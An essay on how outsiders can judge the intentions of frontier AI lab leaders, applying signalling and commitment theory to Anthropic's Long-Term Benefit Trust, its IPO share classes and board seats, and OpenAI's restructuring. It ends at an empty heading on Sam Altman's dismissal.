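# How outsiders can verify the intentions of the people who lead frontier AI labs

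## What outsiders can learn about a leader's intentions

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all aim to be one. A lab's leaders are the founders, chief executives and directors who decide what it builds and releases. Several of these leaders have promised to put safety or the public good ahead of profit. Customers, employees, legislators and everyone else must decide how far to rely on such promises without being in the meetings where leaders weigh safety against revenue.

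Many of the promises take the form of a safety framework or public benefit corporation (PBC) status. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A PBC is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the particular public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

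An intention is a state of mind, so no outsider can inspect it. Leaders may not fully know their own intentions, since few people can predict how they would act with their company's survival at stake. Outsiders can observe what leaders say, what they do to their own disadvantage, and how they behave once a promise becomes hard to keep. They can also find out what limits other people can impose on the leaders, though those limits aren't evidence of what the leaders intend.

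### Two different aims

Public argument about AI companies often confuses learning what leaders want with making it matter less what they want. Suppose an outsider confirms that a board has the power to block a dangerous release, hears about such releases in time and is willing to use its power. The outsider has learned nothing about the chief executive's character, but does not need to for that release. If a founder has given away a fortune for the sake of safety, that is decent evidence about the founder, but it does not restrict what the founder can do, and a successor would be even less constrained.

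A constraint is a rule or body that can stop leaders whatever they intend. Choosing to accept a strong one is also evidence of sincerity, because it would be a bad choice for someone who planned to do what it forbids, but accepting a weak one is very little evidence.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, calls a developer benign if outsiders can be highly confident of four things. First, the developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident or through security so lax that thieves can steal its technology. Second, its statements about risks are complete and accurate. Third, its statements about how people use its technology are also complete and accurate. Fourth, it is not planning to harm others, and any change of plan would show early enough for others to respond.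 Only the fourth condition is about intentions. The other three concern the developer's competence and honesty, and a well-meaning leader can fall short on either.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker is sincere. It can still be informative in some situations. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm, Rayco, that has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows her ability. If a capable Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less capable Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be capable either way, so Rayco would learn nothing from her answer.

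Most statements by lab leaders about how much they care about safety resemble the second case, because leaders gain from a reputation for caring whether or not they do care. That reputation helps them recruit researchers, reassure customers and put off regulation. Farrell and Rabin also describe an intermediate case, taken from earlier work by Crawford and Sobel, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate only somewhat. Rough claims can be credible in that case, but precise ones cannot. *Cheap Talk*, a survey of these models in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, gives the general result that the more biased the expert, the noisier the information. The listener can respond by communicating at greater length, asking additional experts or writing a contract. For an AI company, the additional experts would be auditors and employees.

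Farrell and Rabin think it is silly for people who share a language to treat cheap talk as noise, although doing so is always logically consistent. Listeners do better to start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people lie less than the theory predicts. A promise in exact words is useful even if nobody believes it at the time, because it settles what would later count as breaking it.

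### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would cost an insincere person more than a sincere one. The idea goes back to Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, in which an employer cannot see how productive applicants are. In Spence's example, applicants belong to either a group with productivity 1 or a group with productivity 2. An amount of education *y* costs a member of the first group *y* and a member of the second *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises an applicant's wage by 1.

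With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive applicant would pay 1.5 to gain 1, and so doesn't get the education. The more productive applicant pays 0.75 to gain 1, and so does. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes no one more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

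The size of a cost proves little about a leader's intentions. A large safety research budget, for example, costs the same whether or not the leader cares about catastrophe, and an indifferent leader might still spend the money to keep customers and staff happy. Better evidence comes from acts that are worthwhile only to someone who cares about the public benefit, such as giving up revenue to prevent harm to strangers. Spence adds that a characteristic can be a signal for one kind of job and not for another. Similarly, turning down a weapons contract is evidence of how a lab's leaders view weapons, but weaker evidence of whether they would delay a model that failed a safety test.

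Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to governments and divided costly signals into two types. A leader who sinks costs bears them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands bears a cost only if they later back down, because a domestic audience will punish the retreat. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either type of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war. Fearon leaves open why the model's reasoning against bluffing fails in some real cases. For AI companies, one likely reason is that the audience may not punish a leader who backs down. A public pledge ties a chief executive's hands only if customers, staff or investors would notice a retreat and care enough to act.

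The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), applied this literature to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on failing to follow through, and it sorts them into four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
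| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Policy statements; public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration rules; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

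Some of these examples would fail Spence's test. A testing facility is expensive, but it also helps a company sell reliable products, so an insincere leader might build one too. CSET warns that signals are noisy, that some are unintentional, and that companies may assess the costs differently from governments.

The brief's case study on private companies and their language models counts Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as a costly signal. (Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on the board of Anthropic's rival OpenAI when it was published.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast, as NDTV reported in February 2026, that the company had an early Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of setting off a race, and lost its lead in the market as a result. Losing that lead was a real sacrifice, but the delay is weaker evidence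 of motive if many leaders with no special concern for safety would also have waited. A young company can have ordinary reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product or too few chips to serve it.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change an outsider's estimate that a leader is sincere. Spence describes an employer's learning in the same terms, as a move from prior to posterior probabilities. The rule takes three inputs: how likely the leader was to be sincere before the evidence came in, how likely a sincere leader would be to act this way, and how likely an insincere leader would be to do the same. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

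Start at 50% that a leader is sincere. The leader publishes a pledge that 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of insincere leaders would make. The new probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that instead of the pledge the leader does something that 60% of sincere leaders and only 10% of insincere leaders would do. Then

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 86%.

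The sacrifice is much better evidence of sincerity than the pledge, even though fewer sincere leaders make it. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a sincere leader is to do something than an insincere one, which is 1.125 for the pledge and 6 for the sacrifice. A sceptic who starts out 20% confident that a leader is sincere ends at about 22% after the pledge and 60% after the sacrifice. Further pledges add little, because a leader who was willing to make the first will almost certainly make the tenth, sincere or not, so the ratio for later pledges is close to 1.

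The weak point of the calculation is the assumption that 10% of insincere leaders would have performed the act. If 30% would have, the answer falls from 86% to 67%, and honest observers could easily disagree about which figure is right. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists reasons why the figure is hard to estimate: a company can easily send the signal without performing the deed behind it, and a signal's meaning depends on context and shifts over time as perverse incentives set in. Once journalists and recruits start to treat an act as the mark of a responsible lab, insincere leaders have a reason to perform it, and it becomes weaker evidence. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise, describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. That decision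 is also hard to interpret, because the model was so good at hacking that a leader who feared only lawsuits might have withheld it too.

### Credible commitment

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic text on the second aim, making intentions matter less. It examines the power to bind oneself. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet, his claim becomes true. He has changed his own incentives, so the seller no longer has to guess at his resolve.

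Schelling then points out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract of this kind mostly moves the negotiation to someone else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or have less reason to give in. Likewise, if an AI company's leaders bind themselves to a rule that a board or trustees may waive, the rule holds only as long as those people refuse to waive it.

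Schelling's point about corporations fits AI companies better than his example of house sales, since the companies are making promises to the public rather than bargaining. He notes that corporations have a legal "right to be sued". Without it, a company could not borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could enforce its promises. A company that makes an unenforceable promise gives up that advantage. By this standard, public benefit corporation (PBC) status is a mild commitment. Delaware law accepts a director's decision about how to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The people the company is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce its public purpose; only shareholders with a large enough stake can. The company must report to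 its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. PBC status therefore gives leaders legal room to put the public first, which has some value, but it does much less to pressure leaders who would rather not.

Vague terms also weaken a commitment. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, said it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. But it had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a penalty. Schelling reports that the incentive plan therefore "suffered from implausibility". A lab that promises "appropriate" safeguards, or "more" spending on safety without a starting figure, has the same problem.

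Schelling suggests that parties who distrust each other divide a large bargain into small ones, so that each can test the other with little at stake. Frontier labs release models often, and each release is a small test of whether the lab has followed its safety framework. This approach works only while each party values future trust more than what it could gain by cheating now. Leaders who believe that the first company to build some decisive system will win everything might keep their promises on earlier releases and break them once that system is within reach.

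### From principles to claims that others can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) argued that AI developers had to go beyond statements of principle and make verifiable claims to which others could hold them. Instead of only saying "We take safety seriously," for example, a developer could say "Before release we tested this model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and this outside group saw the results," which is a claim that someone could find to be false. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the paper's many authors, so at least one founder of a frontier lab has known the argument for years.

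Goodwill alone does not make such claims easy to check. Brundage observes that a general-purpose technology has both harmful and harmless uses, and that the information needed to prove good conduct may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions even though cars are a far narrower product. Brundage proposes neutral auditors who could vouch for a claim without publishing all the evidence, and rewards for whistleblowers modelled on those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. International inspectors already visit chemical factories without revealing the owners' secrets, which suggests that the problem can be solved. But Brundage also concedes that decisive proof may require a developer to give up flexibility, which some will find unacceptable.

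### Four questions for every mechanism

Schelling's house buyer had a good commitment only because several things were true together. The seller could see the bet, the third party could collect, $5,000 was enough to hurt, and the third party would not let the buyer off. The same points apply to any board, law, pledge or audit that might hold a lab's leaders to their word:

1. Who can see a breach? If only insiders can, everything depends on whether they may speak.
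2. Who can act on it? A newspaper can expose a breach, but a court or a board can order the company to stop.
3. What does a breach cost the leaders? A fine that the company pays may not trouble them personally, while losing their positions would.
4. Who can change the rule? If the leaders can rewrite it themselves, they need never break it.

The fourth is the easiest to overlook. A company can amend its policy to allow something it had forbidden, do that thing the next day, and never violate the policy. Schelling described a milder version in ordinary bargaining, where a party that wants to retreat looks for a "rationalized reinterpretation" of its original commitment.

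### Why sincere people break promises

A broken promise is evidence of bad faith, but weaker evidence than it feels to the people who relied on it. Suppose, for illustration, that under heavy pressure 70% of insincere leaders and 40% of sincere ones would break a certain promise. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a leader was sincere should lower it to about 36% after the promise is broken, which is still far from certainty that the leader is insincere.

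Competition is the most familiar cause. Schelling describes a game in which both players would be better off if both held back, yet each gains by cheating whatever the other does. A player who moves aggressively may be exploiting the other or protecting himself from exploitation, and the move looks the same from outside. Brundage expects more AI developers to cut corners to avoid falling behind when they cannot see whether rivals are taking precautions. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, a change that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* summarises as a choice to race rivals rather than delay risky AI. A leader may sincerely believe that the world is safer with their own lab in front, but an insincere leader would say the same, so outsiders cannot use the explanation to tell whether a leader is sincere.

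Leaders may also change a promise for good reason. They may have made it when they knew little about the danger, and tests may later show that a threshold was in the wrong place or that a safeguard does not work. Keeping the promise exactly as written would then be foolish. Outsiders can more easily trust a revision that comes before the old rule restricts the lab, and that tightens some rules while loosening others, than one that comes in the week when the old rule would have stopped a release.

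Finally, the person who made the promise may no longer be in charge. Graduates in Spence's model keep their education for life, but a company's reputation for good intentions depends on particular people, who can resign, die or lose a dispute with their board. Their successors may never have shared those intentions. Even perfect knowledge of a founder's intentions would therefore be useful only while the founder stays in control, which depends on who has the power to appoint, overrule and remove the company's leaders.

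## Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire, supervise and dismiss the chief executive. To learn who can overrule a company's leaders, an outsider therefore has to find out who can appoint and remove each director, and who can change those rules. Press releases rarely include all of this information. The certificate of incorporation, also called the charter, sets out the classes of shares and what each class may vote on. Private contracts, such as voting agreements, can require shareholders to vote a certain way. A company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and attach its most important contracts.

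Anthropic is a useful test case because its control structure is unusually complicated and some of the key documents stayed private for three years. Seven co-founders share control: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The Long-Term Benefit Trust might be able to overrule them. Its trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, but may not hold Anthropic stock directly.

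### The trust as designed in 2023

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said PBC status was not enough because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a PBC's directors, so the pressure on directors still comes from people with a financial interest. Anthropic expected advanced AI to have very large effects on people who have no contract with the company and no way to charge it for harm. It wanted a stockholder with votes but no financial stake, who would hold directors to the public purpose as well.

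It therefore created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside counsel and describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The stock let the trustees choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event. The trustees were also to receive advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company.

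Unlike most trusts, which exist to benefit particular people, Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to exist for the sake of an aim. Its aim is the same as the one in Anthropic's charter. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, hold the trustees to account if they neglect that aim. It does not give the public this power, even though the trust exists for the public's benefit.

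Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. The trustees would serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments. They could ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their task, though it could refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

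Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" because the design was an experiment that might need fixing, and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. Schelling's house seller would have had to pay the third party to cancel the bet, but enough of Anthropic's stockholders could rewrite the trust's powers on their own.

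### What outsiders found in the certificate

Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large the supermajority had to be. Its certificate of incorporation, which anyone can obtain from the State of Delaware, contained figures. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), before November 2025 changing the provisions on the trust took either 75% of the voting power, excluding certain kinds of stock, or majorities of both the founders' stock and preferred stock, the kind investors usually buy. Longterm Wiki records that from November 2025 the first figure rose to 85% and the alternative required 75% of the founders' voting common stock.

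Outside investors could therefore use one route only if they were nearly unanimous, and the other route depended on the founders. This was fairly reassuring for anyone worried about investors, but less so for anyone who wanted the trust to restrain the founders. The certificate also required 75% of the directors to approve a change, so the trust's directors could block one once they held three of the five seats.

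The certificate also gave the trust its full power on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The eight months ended in November 2024.

It was still unclear whether stockholders who met the thresholds could act alone. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, read the certificate as amended in September 2026 and found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. If the failsafe existed, loops reasoned, it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published the voting agreement, which the trust appeared to have signed and which could in principle have committed the trust to appoint directors in a certain way.

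These gaps supported a lasting suspicion that the trust might be powerless. The AI Lab Watch essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It was fair to put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but secrecy alone does not show that the hidden terms were bad. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and its rules undisclosed.

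### The structure for the stock market listing

Four days later Anthropic filed the prospectus for a November stock market listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, most of which exist to allocate control.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in all |
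| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | One share, held by the founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Election and removal of the trust's directors |

The "general votes" in the table cover almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. The founders vote their single Class F share by majority, so any four of the seven can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Wise also notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no part in the vote.

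Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes what would weaken or end the founders' control. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. If Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, the Class F share disappears. Issuing new stock, or selling or giving away other shares, does not dilute its voting power. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They would keep their majority of the general votes even after giving most of that stake away, as they have pledged to do.

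*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, among the contracts filed with the prospectus, under which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities. The proxies add little while the founders already have 50.1%, but they could matter if the Class F share ended.

Anthropic states on the cover page of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" directors who will form a majority of the board. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The seventh director is an important exception to the trust's authority. The trust nominates that director, but nobody can appoint or remove them without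 the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies as one because of the trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's supposed majority therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that can reject the trust's nominee for the deciding seat.

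### Who can amend or end the trust now

Anthropic published the trust agreement with the filing. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, alongside five charter and bylaw documents. Large parts of the commercial contracts in the same package, mostly prices and revenue targets, are blacked out. Publication settles the oldest complaint about the trust, that outsiders could not check its powers. But Anthropic published the agreement only when it was preparing to sell shares to the public, three years after it began to cite the trust as a reason to rely on the company.

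The trust's own share has no expiry date, Lichtenberg reports, but that does not protect it from amendment. One of the main conclusions of *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class E stock matters most for overruling the trust. Shortly before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes it as a vote on specified protections.

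This arrangement has weakened outside investors. They can never hold more than 49.9% of the general votes, so they cannot end the trust over the founders' opposition in an ordinary shareholder vote. In 2023 the obvious danger was that investors with billions at stake would vote to end the trust when it became inconvenient. The founders are now the people best placed to end it, although the trust is supposed to be able to overrule them.

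The employees' vote could be a serious obstacle to the founders. Many staff might refuse to help remove a safeguard that attracted them to the company, and the founders have no Class E stock with which to outvote them. But management hires the employees, much of their wealth may be in Anthropic stock, and Rijo notes that they lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, so they might well side with the founders in a dispute over an expensive delay. The vote would be most useful if the founders wanted to abolish the trust for reasons they could not defend to their own staff.

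Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends or passes to a holder with no commitment to the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions under such a holder. Only the directors' duties under PBC law would then remain, and the public cannot enforce them.

An investigator checking the trust's strength should start with the amendment clauses in Exhibit 99.1 and the charter, and should keep copies of both. Anthropic changed its charter in September 2026 and drew up another version for the listing a few weeks later. Comparing the versions shows which protections have become stronger or weaker.

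### Could the trust dismiss the chief executive?

The trustees cannot overrule the founders directly. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to work through the board, where dismissing Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes would need four of seven votes.

The trust can be sure of choosing three directors but not of how they will vote, because directors are supposed to use their own judgement and one it appointed may come to admire the chief executive. It can replace such directors, but that takes time and makes the dispute obvious to everyone. The founders can also be sure of choosing three directors, and before the listing Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the seats that the trust did not fill. The table assumes that each group votes together and that a majority of the votes cast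 is enough.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh director agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 | He goes |
| Seventh director agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| Seventh seat is empty and he may not vote | 3 | 2 | He goes |

So the trust can't dismiss the chief executive on its own. It needs the seventh director's vote, and the nominating committee could refuse a nominee known to want a new chief executive. The founders can't install an ally on their own either, because the trust makes the nomination. The seat will probably go to someone acceptable to both sides, whom neither can easily remove afterwards. If that director later lost confidence in the chief executive, the founders would have no quick way to prevent a fourth vote against him.

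The same count applies to less dramatic decisions. Three directors cannot stop the release of a dangerous model if the other four want to go ahead. The trust can block a release through the board only if it learns of the problem in time and the seventh director sides with it.

An empty seat favours the founders. In early October 2026, according to loops, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. Its directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May (loops presumes because of a conflict of interest), and the trust had not replaced him. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected.

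That left three directors on each side, and under the certificate then in force the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A trust entitled to choose a majority of the board could therefore have lost to management on most questions just because the search for a new director was slow. A vote on removing the chief executive would presumably have counted as a conflict, but a tied motion would still have failed unless the conflict also barred him from casting his ordinary vote as a director.

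The trust's majority lasted less than seven weeks. Anthropic announced the appointment of Narasimhan, the trust's fourth director, on 14 April 2026, and Kreps left in May. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan take the three seats that the trust controls outright under the new structure, the empty seat is the seventh, where the nominating committee has a veto.

Even if the trust won a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep him on the board as one of the directors they elect, and they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Staff and investors could also make it impossible for a new chief executive to run the company. The AI Lab Watch essay includes a warning, based on events at OpenAI, that power in an AI company may not be distributed as it is on paper. These risks might deter the trust from attempting a dismissal even when it had the votes.

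### Is the trust weak?

Critics have three main reasons for thinking so besides the seat count. One is how trustees are chosen. The company chose the first five, and trustees have since had to consult the chief executive before choosing new ones. This requirement gives the chief executive no veto, but trustees who value a good working relationship with management may avoid candidates it dislikes.

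Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. By October 2026 his fellow trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Unlike Christiano, none of the four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a similar complaint that at least one director the trust appointed to the board has no visible focus on extreme risks.

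This criticism has some force, because a trustee who cannot judge a technical claim about a model's dangers has to rely on company staff who answer to the chief executive. But someone who has run a central bank during a crisis may be better prepared to defy a powerful executive than a researcher who depends on AI companies for access and jobs. Above all, the trustees need independent technical advice, which they could ask for under their right to request resources from the company.

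Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, raised another objection, telling Ortutay that the trust cannot determine what directors or managers do each day. If trustees disagree with a decision, they have to go to the effort of removing directors, and may be unable to remove a majority. Anthropic intended this limit. In 2023 it said that it expected the trust to deal with extreme events rather than ordinary business, for example by making sure that leaders have reason to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. But leaders may decide how to handle an extreme event over months of ordinary meetings about budgets, staffing and release dates. By the time the trustees recognise an emergency, replacing directors could take too long.

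The last reason for doubt is that the trust is not publicly known to have ever removed a director, stopped a decision or openly opposed management. Anthropic says that the trust advises the board and leadership as well as selecting directors, and private advice could have changed decisions without outsiders knowing. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year, closes with a commentary from the trust. That would be a natural place for trustees to voice a disagreement, although Anthropic publishes the report.

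Silence from the trust is weak evidence that it is passive. Suppose a vigilant trust had a 60% chance of getting through its first three years without a public clash, and a passive one had a 95% chance. An observer who initially thought the trust was 50% likely to be vigilant should lower that to about 39% after three years without a clash. Silence would be stronger evidence if the trustees had strong reason to resist a decision, such as a release that broke Anthropic's own safety rules, and still didn't object publicly.

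Defenders of the trust can point first to its independence from investors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company, so they do not profit when the share price rises. Few companies let people with no financial interest in the outcome elect directors. The amendment rules have also been hard for investors to satisfy, and the founders' share now makes it even harder for investors to override the trust.

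KSL reports that two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and that a third, Hastings, is the lead independent director. If Anthropic's staff bring a serious safety problem to that committee, the first directors to hear of it will be people whom the trust chose and can replace. This makes it harder for the founders to keep information from the trust's directors, though it does not give those directors a veto.

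The trust should also matter more as founders leave. Once their share ends, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the company by replacing directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. A successor with no special concern for safety would then face a much stronger trust than the founders do, unless the founders and employees have weakened it by then.

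The terms of the listing are weak evidence of the founders' motives. Leaders who meant never to let anyone overrule them would want a majority of the general votes and a say over the deciding director. So would sincere leaders who feared that investors, or an untested group of trustees, might push the company in the wrong direction. The choice of the seventh director will be more informative. If the trust nominates someone with a history of criticising Anthropic and Daniela Amodei's committee consents, the founders will have accepted an avoidable risk of losing a vote.

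## Who can overrule OpenAI's executives

OpenAI's executives formally have a stronger overseer than Anthropic's founders do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a guaranteed right to choose only three of Anthropic's seven directors, while a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company. The trust is not known to have used its power against a chief executive, but the nonprofit's board publicly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned to the job four days later.

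### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors, and the people it exists to benefit don't elect them either. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are everyone.

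In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's leaders feared that a race in the last stages would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. The company could lose almost everything by keeping this promise, and its own leaders would judge whether a rival fitted the description.

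To raise money, OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 and capped what its investors could earn. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which managed the company and kept the right to govern any AGI it built. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control. Under the proposal, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

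Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans, and so was Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, although the profit caps would still go. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the three arrangements:

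| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
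| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold |

OpenAI's leaders were willing to give up the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept it because two officials had the legal power to object.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

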